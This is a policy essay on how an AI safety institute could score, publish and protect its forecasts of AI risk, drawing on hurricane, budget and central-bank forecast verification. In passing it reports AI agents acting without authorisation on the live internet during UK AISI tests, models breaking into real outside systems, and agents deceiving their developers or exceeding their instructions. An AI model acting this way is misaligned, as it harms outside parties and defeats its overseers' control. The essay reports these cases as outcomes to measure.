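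In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains that ForecastBench uses an index on which 100 is perfect and constant guesses of 50% earn 50. The superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8, both equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10. These scores are much nearer to guessing than to perfection.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the superforecasters answered in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since, so the institute has to adjust for how hard the questions were. It warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Second, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is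 fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The other weakness, which matters more to governments, is that forecasters see the market's price before they answer questions taken from markets. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with that price. The price was more accurate than 442 of them, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, came closest to beating it. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68.1 on these questions with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than guessing. The leading systems would probably lose less accuracy without the price because they can search for evidence. But an institute will often ask questions that no market covers, and the published scores may overstate AI's accuracy on those.

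In tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the AI systems are not compared with old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest tournament a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

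AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. One finished third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a superforecaster who works with one of the competing companies, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

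### What cheap forecasts change for governments

A government can now get a second opinion from an AI system, where it once had to hire forecasters for weeks or hope that a public platform had asked the right question. The better AI entrants in one Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 a question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, so forecasts on 1,000 questions would cost about $1,400. An institute could compare each of its own forecasts with an AI system's, which would help show whether a good score came from skill or from easy questions. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* already presents experts' forecasts on American politics alongside those of the Metaculus community and three AI systems.

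Low cost also makes it practical to ask many more questions. A minister could have 50 forecasts about AI-enabled attacks instead of one, broken down by type of target, attacker and date. This would partly answer the complaint that officials cannot tell from a single probability what is driving a risk. People would still have to write the questions carefully and judge the outcomes, and an agency could not send secret evidence to a commercial service.

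AI systems are less proven at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a law passes, which are the forecasts ministers ask for most. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI much worse at these forecasts. Experts there thought it had improved but was still worse than the best people. To test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision, the institute is using a computer strategy game, which researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

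Harford raises a different concern, that officials who buy a forecast miss the thinking they would have done to produce one. In a planning exercise, experts and decision-makers consider possible futures together, and they could use a cheap forecast as an excuse to skip it.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the institute began using AI systems to forecast catastrophes. Its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, uses the four highest-scoring models on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with short reasons. The dashboard shows each model's forecast and the median of the four.

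An AI-caused catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its immediate cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents the first results alongside the expert panel's answers to a similar question a few months earlier.

| Deadline | Four AI models, median | Expert panel, median |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
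| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so three of the forecasts must have been at least 4.5%, and only Opus 5's was 1.5%. A risk of 0.01% in the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030 also implies that the yearly risk must rise more than tenfold after the first year.

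The institute cites AI's results on ForecastBench as a reason to take the forecasts seriously. Those results show that the systems can find evidence, use past frequencies and avoid overconfidence on questions that resolve soon. But an AI-caused catastrophe has no past frequency and no market price that is a reliable guide to it, and good scores on ordinary questions do not show that a model can distinguish a 0.47% chance from a 5% chance. As with other rare events, waiting will not help much. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, that will favour the panel's 2% over the models' 6% by only 1.04 to 1.

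The forecasts also depend on how fast AI will improve. When the dashboard's models assumed faster progress over the next six months than they had predicted, their forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. Good forecasters have done worst at predicting the speed of AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, though some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that such misses show a real weakness.

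### AI models as judges of AI risk

Developers chose what their AI models learned from and how the models should talk about the dangers of AI. A company could train a model to reassure its users, or train it on essays warning of disaster, and either choice might change the model's answer about how dangerous AI is without any new evidence. All four models on the dashboard came from two companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts.

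In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) tested how much models agree by asking 241 of them, without web access, for the probability that AI will ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the equivalent range was 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that their answers are probably an average of what people have written, shaped by training, rather than independent judgements.

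More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, but price is only a rough guide to capability, and expensive models may have been trained on different texts. The dashboard's models look for new evidence, which is an improvement. However, a web search for the risk of an AI catastrophe will also return other people's estimates, possibly including those of the expert panel that the institute compares the models with.

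Agreement with people also doesn't prove that a model is right. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) found that a panel of language models could agree more closely with a panel of human experts than two human panels agreed with each other. The models took minutes instead of months. But nobody can observe these risks directly, so the researchers could test only whether the models met minimum conditions, such as good calibration on related questions with known answers.

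One of the dashboard's forecasts can be scored soon. In September 2026, the models' median forecast was that the best AI system would score 176 on the index of general ability on 10 March 2027. If the actual score is much higher, that will suggest that AI systems underestimate AI progress, as earlier human forecasters did.

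## Government forecasters that already publish their records

Weather and economic agencies have graded their own forecasts in public for years. The National Hurricane Center, part of the US National Weather Service, has a *Forecast Verification* page (2025) that links to yearly reports on its accuracy going back to 1968. The Congressional Budget Office (2025), or CBO, forecasts the American economy and federal budget on the assumption that current laws stay broadly the same. A 2011 law requires its British counterpart, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), to evaluate its forecasts every year and explain its errors, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The Bank of England, which sets UK interest rates, started later and published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) in January 2026.

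| Body | What it forecasts | How it measures error | Why it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Hurricane Center | A storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead, and the chance that a storm will form | Distance from the actual position, difference in wind speed, calibration | Custom, plus targets under a 1993 law |
| CBO | The US economy and federal budget | Percentage error for revenue and spending, share of GDP for the deficit | Apparently custom |
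| OBR | The UK economy and public finances | Difference between forecast and outcome | The 2011 law |
| Bank of England | Inflation, growth, wages and unemployment up to three years ahead | Typical size of error, bias, use of available information | A 2024 review recommended it |

In all four cases the body's own staff do the grading, but they rely largely on public data, so outsiders can check the results.

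### Hurricane forecasts and their baseline

Every six hours during a storm, the hurricane centre forecasts the storm's position and wind speed at eight times over the next five days. After the season, staff compare these forecasts with the "best track", their reconstruction of what each storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average position error for the Atlantic in 2025 of 20 nautical miles for forecasts 12 hours ahead and 162 for those five days ahead.

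Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the centre also runs a simple model that knows only how past storms behaved and how the present one is moving. It defines skill as the percentage by which the official forecast reduces that model's error:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

At 48 hours the official error was 53.4 nautical miles and the skill was 72%, which implies that the simple model's error was about 190 nautical miles.

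The centre's errors are hard to interpret without a baseline, because storms are harder to predict in some years than in others. Under the 1993 law on government performance, the centre has yearly targets for its 48-hour Atlantic forecasts, and in 2025 it missed both. The position error was 53.4 nautical miles against a target of 52, and the wind speed error was 13.7 knots against a target of 10. The wind speed miss came in a year when many storms strengthened unusually fast, and the simple model's wind errors were up to 90% larger than their recent average. Measured against that model, the centre's skill stayed near its record. In the eastern Pacific, the centre set accuracy records the same year, but the simple model's position errors were also smaller than usual at most ranges, so the storms were probably somewhat easier to forecast.

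An AI safety institute with a fixed target for its Brier score would have the same problem. It would do better to measure how much more accurate its forecasts are than those of a simple rule, such as assuming that current trends continue. Even the median forecast in the 2022 tournament did not clearly beat that rule.

The centre also publishes probabilities. In 2025 it made 664 forecasts of the chance, in steps of 10%, that a patch of disturbed weather in the Atlantic would become a tropical cyclone. Its two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low when forecasters gave a chance of 70–90%. Its seven-day forecasts were too low in the 10–30% range. An AI safety institute would take decades to make that many forecasts, though many of the centre's concern the same patch of weather because it issues new ones every six hours.

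The centre scores its forecasts of rare events with the "critical success index", which an AI institute could borrow. Storms were strengthening rapidly in only about 10% of the 2025 Atlantic forecasts, so someone who never predicted rapid strengthening could be right about 90% of the time. The index therefore ignores correct predictions that nothing will happen. It divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. In the earlier example of an agency reviewing 100 reports of suspicious activity, the agency would score 0.36 if it were slow to warn, 0.30 if it were quick to warn, and 0.45 if it were quick to warn and had better analysis. The index thus rewards better analysis, while simply warning more often lowers the score in this example. But it works only with yes-or-no warnings, not probabilities, and it can't help with a catastrophe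 that has never happened.

The centre does not seem to have been penalised for missing its targets. Cangialosi and colleagues explain the wind speed miss and mention no penalty. The record is more useful for choosing between methods. In 2025 the centre used AI weather models in its live forecasting for the first time. It scored Google DeepMind's model and its own official forecasts on the same storms, and found that the model was slightly better at predicting the position of Atlantic storms up to three days ahead. Over about two decades, the centre has cut the errors in its one- to three-day position forecasts by about 75%. Better models and observations probably account for most of that improvement, but without scores nobody could tell which changes helped.

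### Budget forecasts when policy changes

The CBO projects the budget under current law, and Congress then changes the law. Before calculating its errors, the office adjusts the old projection for laws passed since. This is a practical way to score a conditional forecast after its condition has failed, but it relies on the office's own estimate of the new laws' effects.

Tariffs complicated the results for fiscal year 2025 because President Trump raised them without new legislation. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) therefore gives CBO's errors with and without customs duties. CBO's June 2024 revenue projection was 6% too low with them and 4% too low without them. Its deficit projection was too high by 0.7% of GDP with them and 0.3% without them.

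The Congressional Budget Office got the deficit wrong by $214 billion, a smaller error than its past average of 1.1% of GDP (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (Congressional Budget Office, 2025) also compares the office's economic forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with those of the administration and private forecasters. A new AI forecaster would have no such record in its first years, so its critics would be judging it on a handful of results.

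The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a legal duty to evaluate its forecasts, so its evaluations can't lapse even after a bad year, unlike the American prediction market and the Canadian secretariat's scoring. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes a large part of the OBR's forecast errors for 2024–25 to unexpected shocks, especially the jump in energy prices in 2022. It also tests the office's assumptions about how government spending and taxes affect the economy. The OBR gives the Treasury a final copy only two working days before publication, which leaves ministers little time to press for changes.

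However, a law can't ensure that the explanations are right. A forecaster who is allowed to blame shocks for a miss will be tempted to do so every time. The Bank of England's recent history shows how outsiders can test that excuse.

### The Bank of England's inflation miss

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4% later that year and then fall back towards its 2% target. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank measures its typical error by squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root, so large misses count heavily. For inflation one year ahead, this figure rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25.

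Bank staff then reran the August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices. This removed about 4 of the 8.2 points, and they attribute most of the rest to other global factors. They also compared the Bank with outside forecasters, whose one-year inflation errors over 2015–25 were about 10% larger. These checks support the Bank's claim that much of the miss was bad luck. But another comparison exposed a weakness in the Bank's one-year unemployment forecasts. A formula that used only past unemployment had errors about 20% smaller, partly because the government kept extending its pandemic job support scheme.

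Bad luck also doesn't explain why the Bank's medium-term inflation forecasts stayed too low after 2022, as its staff acknowledge. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that the Bank reacted too slowly. They show that it could have corrected its forecasts because its errors were growing and all in the same direction. Comparing the Bank with other forecasters can't settle this dispute, since they may all have been slow. Their argument also applies to AI, where most forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress.

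The bad record led to criticism and reform. A House of Lords committee said the Bank had relied too much on "inadequate forecasting models", the Jersey Evening Post reported. By then the Bank had asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that accuracy had worsened about as much at other central banks. But he also found that the Bank's software was out of date and that staff were too busy producing the next forecast to spend enough time maintaining the models behind it. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 recommendations, one of which led to the new evaluation report.

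Publishing that report brought more criticism. Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts* put "repeatedly wrong" in quotation marks, though the Bank's own phrase was "repeatedly too low". The report also found that the Bank was at least as accurate as the average outside forecaster. Officials have some reason to fear that journalists will use a published record against them, but the Bank kept its power to set interest rates and plans further evaluations.

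### The retreat from published probabilities

For many years the Bank has also published "fan charts", whose shaded bands show how likely it thinks different outcomes are. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) tested these charts by checking where each outcome fell in the Bank's forecast distribution. If the charts are well calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. The inflation charts passed this test, but the growth charts did less well. Three of the seven researchers work at the Bank.

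A good result over two decades can hide a very large error. The Bank based the charts partly on its past errors, which had been small, so an inflation rate eight points above the central forecast must have looked almost impossible in 2021. The Bank's own evaluation does not address this because it grades only the central forecasts, not the probabilities around them.

Bernanke recommended abolishing the fan charts, arguing that they had "weak conceptual foundations" and attracted little public attention. He proposed that the Bank instead publish its past errors and describe alternative scenarios. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the Bank decided to keep the charts "for now", but to base them on past errors alone and express its judgement about the balance of risks in words. The charts would therefore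 no longer record policymakers' own judgement as a probability.

In April 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) offered three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, objected to any lasting move away from a central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations* (2026), Taylor defended the fan chart and said that scenarios "cannot provide a baseline probability distribution". The November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again included a central forecast, alongside two scenarios.

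The Bank had reasonable grounds for using scenarios, which help a committee plan for events it can't predict. But nobody can score a scenario without a probability. An institute with a poor record could switch to scenarios and appear more thoughtful while becoming impossible to check. The International AI Safety Report already describes three paths for AI progress that can't be scored because they have no probabilities.

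### The National Risk Register

The UK government publishes probabilities for emergencies in its National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", such as a severe pandemic, and place it in one of five likelihood bands. In the 2023 edition, the bands run from below 0.2% to above 25%, for the chance of the scenario happening within two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards. This gives a grader an event, a period and a range of probabilities, which is more than most government statements about AI provide.

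Nobody appears to have published a score for these bands, and scoring them would be difficult. If 30 independent risks each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be a 40% chance that none of them did, so one edition would provide little evidence of whether the bands were accurate. The scenarios are also planning tools, and a real emergency may not match any of them. The 2017 edition treated pandemic influenza separately from other new infectious diseases, and suggested that an outbreak of one of those other diseases might kill up to 100 people in the UK. COVID-19 was not influenza, but its death toll was far closer to the influenza scenario. A grader could count the 2017 edition as a correct warning of a pandemic or as a disastrous underestimate. The official inquiry took the harsher view and concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

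AI has no likelihood band of its own. The 2023 register listed it as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency, and in 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid could still fall under the register's bands for cyber attacks, but those bands do not show how much of the risk comes from AI.

### Where AI risk differs

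The Bank prefers to grade its growth forecasts against figures published three years later, because statisticians revise the early ones. But economists broadly agree on what they are measuring, whereas AI evaluators replace their tests as models master them. By the time a forecast about "cyber capability" is due to be scored, the term may refer to a different test. An institute could keep running its old tests to score old forecasts, but it would learn little from a test that every model passes.

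Economic forecasts, unlike storm forecasts, also affect what they predict, because investors read the Bank's forecasts and the Bank changes interest rates to bring inflation back to target. An AI institute is more like a central bank than a weather service in this respect. Attackers add a further difficulty because they may look for targets that a government has said are unlikely to be hit.

The Bank handles part of this problem by stating its assumptions and later rerunning the forecast with the actual figures. It can do this because it has equations that link energy prices to inflation. No AI safety institute has a tested model that links the abilities of AI systems to the number of attacks. If attacks rose faster than an institute had forecast, it could not use the Bank's method to tell whether it had misjudged the technology, the attackers or the defences.

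## What an accountable system would require

An AI safety institute that wanted a public record like the hurricane centre's would start without decades of data or a tested model of the risk. It would also have to set the rules for scoring its forecasts before making the first one, because anyone who chose the rules afterwards could make the record look better or worse.

### Which questions to ask

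Questions about AI capabilities are the easiest to settle because the institute runs the tests itself and can have an answer within weeks, but a model's success in a laboratory may never lead to harm. Questions about incidents, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment, concern real events, but someone has to notice and report them. Questions about misuse are closest to what ministers want to know and are the hardest to settle, because attackers hide their methods.

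Graders can usually score a forecast that depends on a policy only if that policy is adopted. Questions about safeguards avoid this problem because a laboratory can test the same model with its safeguards on and off, which lets graders score the forecasts for both cases. The results may not hold outside the laboratory, however.

An institute that asked only about capabilities would build up a record quickly, but the record would have limited use. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the organisers of the American intelligence tournaments made a similar mistake by choosing questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy. It recommends that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

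CNAS's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017) includes a case study of a State Department bureau that used crowd forecasts when deciding how much to invest in technology for clearing drug crops by hand in Colombia. The forecasts had the most effect when they differed from what the bureau already believed, and when it had a way of turning probabilities into a choice. This is only one office's experience, but it suggests that an AI safety institute should start from a decision, such as whether hospitals must replace old equipment, and ask which forecast would change it.

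### Who writes the criteria and who settles the outcome

The institute's staff understand the tests best, but they also know which questions they are likely to get right. Tetlock and Mellers recommend "adversarial collaboration", in which people on opposing sides agree beforehand on a test that could change their minds. An institute could ask two critics to approve each criterion, one who thinks the institute exaggerates AI risk and one who thinks it understates the risk. Tetlock and Mellers also describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

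The British institute's July 2026 incident, in which AI agents acted without authorisation on the live internet, shows how easily a question can fail that test. Press coverage reported that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine of 43 runs, or 21%, for the company's model, Claude Mythos 5. If the institute had forecast whether agents would do this in at least 10% of runs, the answer would depend on which runs the criterion included.

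The incident is also a reason not to let an institute decide whether its own forecasts came true. The British institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. If it had forecast such an incident, it would have been judging an event that its own set-up made possible. An institute can also affect whether a capability forecast comes true, perhaps without meaning to, by making the test harder or easier.

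An outside resolver would need access to the test logs and no stake in the result. Anthropic set a partial precedent in October 2026, when it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A resolver would need similar independence from the institute, which is difficult if the institute pays the resolver. A legislature's audit body, such as Britain's National Audit Office, has that independence but would have to hire technical experts.

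Ideally, two people would settle each question independently and publish how often they disagreed. They should also publish how many questions they could not settle, so that vague questions do not make the record look better than it is.

### What to compare the forecasts with

Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to show how their records compare with those of competitors who use only public information. For an AI safety institute, the competitors could be human forecasters, AI systems and a simple rule that extends current trends. The institute and its competitors should submit forecasts at the same time so that they can't copy one another.

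If the institute did better than outsiders, the reason might be skill or access to confidential test results. It could find out which by asking some staff who had not seen those results to answer the same questions. If they did as well as their colleagues, the confidential results added little.

Ministers may care more about missed attacks than about false alarms, and Tetlock and Mellers suggest adjusting scores to reflect such preferences. The obvious adjustment would encourage dishonesty. Suppose the grader multiplies the squared error by five whenever the event happens. An analyst who believes the chance is *p* then gets the best expected score by stating

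*q* = 5*p* / (5*p* + 1 − *p*).

If missed attacks are penalised more heavily than false alarms, an assessor who believes an attack has a 20% chance can get the best expected score by reporting 56%. A minister who asked for fewer missed attacks would therefore get exaggerated probabilities. It is safer to give important questions more weight whatever the outcome, so that assessors still score best by reporting what they believe, and to let ministers choose the probability at which they will act.

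### Whose score it is

Scoring individuals helps an agency find its best forecasters. It would also let the agency test whether the analysts whom managers praise for sound methods are more accurate, a question Tetlock and Mellers want answered. But Samotin and colleagues note that many intelligence analysts reportedly worry that their probability estimates would count too heavily in performance reviews.

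That worry is reasonable when each person makes few forecasts. If 30 equally good analysts each make 20 independent forecasts at 80%, and each forecast has an 80% chance of being right, there is a 62% chance that at least one analyst will be wrong eight or more times. That analyst's Brier score would be at least 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Since the analysts are equally good, a manager who dismissed the one with the worst score would be punishing bad luck.

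Scoring only the institution avoids this problem but may leave no one feeling responsible. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the institution's score, give each team its own score, and show individuals their own scores privately. Managers could use individual scores to decide who needs training, but not to set pay or promotion until there were enough forecasts to separate skill from luck. The accountability experiment found benefits from scoring volunteers who had little to lose, so it doesn't support raising the stakes quickly.

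### When results appear and how errors are explained

Analysts learn more from frequent results, but the public may read too much into a bad quarter. The institute could give staff their results monthly and publish an annual report that combines several years of results. It should fix the publication date well in advance, so that a minister cannot delay the report until after an election.

The record of some outcomes will change after the institute has scored them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems. In August Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth case, from January. A grader checking in the spring whether any such incident had happened in January would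 have recorded "no". Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

One method is to ask whether someone will *report* an incident by a certain date. This makes the answer final, but it rewards an institute for predicting that incidents will be kept secret. Another is to settle each question provisionally at the deadline and again a year later, and to publish both scores. The second method measures the risk itself more closely.

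Forecasters can usually find an excuse for a miss. With each forecast, the institute should therefore write down its main assumptions, such as how fast open-weight models will improve, so that an outsider can later check whether a miss came from a wrong assumption or faulty reasoning. It should explain its largest errors, and also a random selection of its successes so that it notices when it was right for the wrong reasons.

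### Four levels of openness

An institute could publish its forecasts immediately, publish them after a delay, seal them for an inspector or legislature to score, or score them internally.

| Concern | Full publication | Delayed publication | Sealed forecasts | Internal scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A precise number may hint at a source | Less risk once the source is out of use | Safe if the inspector has clearance | Safe |
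| Misuse of the information | May show attackers a weak target | Low if the weakness is gone | Low unless someone leaks it | Low unless someone leaks it |
| Commercial confidentiality | May reveal an unreleased model's abilities | Low once the model is public | The inspector sees company data | Only the institute sees company data |
| Market effects | May move share prices | Small | None unless insiders trade | None unless insiders trade |
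| Political pressure | Anyone can see a change | Ministers may extend the delay | Depends on the inspector's independence | Managers can end it quietly |

Hospitals, companies and the public can act on a forecast only if it is published in full, and full publication also makes interference easiest to see. The institute can lower the risks of publication by forecasting attacks on a whole sector instead of one type of equipment, avoiding questions about named companies, and releasing forecasts outside trading hours.

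Delaying publication of a forecast does not affect its score but removes its value as a warning. Delay suits forecasts that would help an attacker for a limited time, provided the institute sets the release date when it makes the forecast.

A sealed forecast needs proof that nobody altered it later. The institute can write the forecast in a file and run the file through a standard program that produces a short code, or "hash". Changing a single character in the file would produce a different code. The institute publishes the code straight away and the file after the deadline, and anyone can then check that they match. The file must also contain a long string of random characters. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording could work out the code for every percentage from 1 to 99 and see which one matched.

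Even with the code, an institute could seal two forecasts of the same event, one at 10% and one at 90%, and later reveal only the more accurate one. The inspector should therefore keep a numbered register of every sealed forecast, and the institute should publish the total. The public would still have to trust the inspector's judgment that the questions were worth asking.

Internal scoring lets analysts practise on sensitive subjects without public embarrassment. On Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting platform, officials forecast events such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a certain date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). But secrecy does not prevent manipulation. One official interviewed by Ciocca and colleagues said there had been "a fair amount of gaming" in the classified American system. An internal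 record also gives outsiders no reason to trust the institute.

When the evidence belongs to a company, the institute could publish the number without the reasons. METR tested a version of this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help rival developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. The institute should insist on the same right.

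The institute should probably publish most capability forecasts, delay publishing those about specific weaknesses, and seal those based on secret intelligence. It would have to decide whether to publish, delay or seal each forecast before it knew the outcome, because otherwise it could keep its failed forecasts sealed.

### Data that could settle the questions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code gives companies two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. But the Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports, so a forecaster could use them only if the office agreed to release totals.

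California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must publish an anonymized summary of the reports every year from 2027.

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed would probably not qualify, so the state could report no incidents for a year in which AI agents had entered real companies' systems. The law also covers only models trained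 with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a capable model might need fewer.

Institutes' own tests are more regular. A repeated test gives a clear result if the institute keeps the task, number of attempts and computing budget the same. The institute should keep some harder tests in reserve for when every model passes the current ones.

Official cyber statistics record only the harm that people notice and report. The NCSC counts incidents that victims bring to it, the FBI counts complaints, and the British government's yearly Cyber Security Breaches Survey relies on what organisations have detected. None of these is designed to measure AI's part in attacks. METR (2026) offers an unofficial alternative in its June progress report, where it grades incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was. These grades help describe incidents, but two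 graders might disagree about them.

Gaps in reporting can distort a score even when nobody cheats. Suppose there are 100 AI-assisted break-ins in 2026 and another 100 in 2027, but investigators recognise 40 in the first year and 60 in the second. The official count rises by 50%, and an institute that predicted a sharp increase gets a good score even though there was no increase. To detect this, the resolver could re-examine a random sample of each year's cases, using the same method for both years.

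### Protection from political pressure

In April 2025 the US National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the United States. President Trump had claimed the opposite to justify deporting people under a wartime law. In May, after the assessment became public, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office accused them of politicising intelligence, while critics said she had dismissed them because the finding was unwelcome.

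On 1 August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier the bureau had reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July and had cut its figures for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump said, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged.

A public record of accuracy would probably not have saved Collins's job, since he was removed within weeks of a judgement that might take years to verify. McEntarfer's dismissal is more worrying for supporters of scoring. The bureau had revised its figures openly, as it does every month, and Trump treated the revisions as proof of manipulation. An institute that settled its questions provisionally and later corrected the answers could face the same accusation.

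A fixed term of office is not enough protection, since McEntarfer was dismissed during a four-year term. A law could allow dismissal only for misconduct, but American presidents dispute Congress's power to impose such limits. Making a dismissal pointless may be more effective. If the institute deposits each new forecast with an outside resolver the same day, and the law fixes the publication date, a new director can stop future forecasts but cannot hide the old ones. Ministers should also see the results only shortly before publication, as with the yearly reports in which Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility evaluates its own forecasts.

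The resolver needs protection too. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, in January 2025. In the United States the Government Accountability Office would be a safer choice, because it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head. Britain's institute is part of a ministry, so ministers could end its forecasts without a vote in Parliament. If institutes in several countries agreed to answer the same questions, a government that withdrew would at least do so publicly.

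These protections would not stop a nervous director from avoiding embarrassing subjects. For that reason, outsiders should choose some of the questions.

### What earlier proposals recommend

Researchers at Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, have argued for years that American agencies should forecast in probabilities and score those forecasts against what happens (for example, Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021, *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*). The centre's 2022 white paper recommends explicit percentages, prediction polls instead of a prediction market, and both classified and unclassified platforms, possibly open to allies. It also recommends adding the use of forecasts to analysts' professional rules. One official suggested rounding to the nearest 5% to avoid overstating the method's precision.

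Turan and colleagues propose that a federally funded research centre, such as one run by RAND or MITRE, operate a pilot forecasting programme for ODNI. This would give forecasting an institutional host, which the American prediction market lacked when its funding ran out. Policymakers could request forecasts through a simple formal process, and officials would later review how the forecasts had influenced decisions. This review would be valuable because an agency could have an excellent Brier score even if nobody read its forecasts. Turan headed the forecasting platform Metaculus at the time, and so had an interest in the government's use of such methods.

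Both proposals present crowd forecasts as a complement to ordinary analysis and aim mainly to give officials better forecasts. An AI safety institute could follow nearly all of their advice without letting the public judge its record. Tetlock and Mellers ask for more openness, since they want agencies to explain to elected politicians how they measure their accuracy. But they would begin that conversation in closed meetings to avoid another round of blame.

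### Reviewing the reasoning instead

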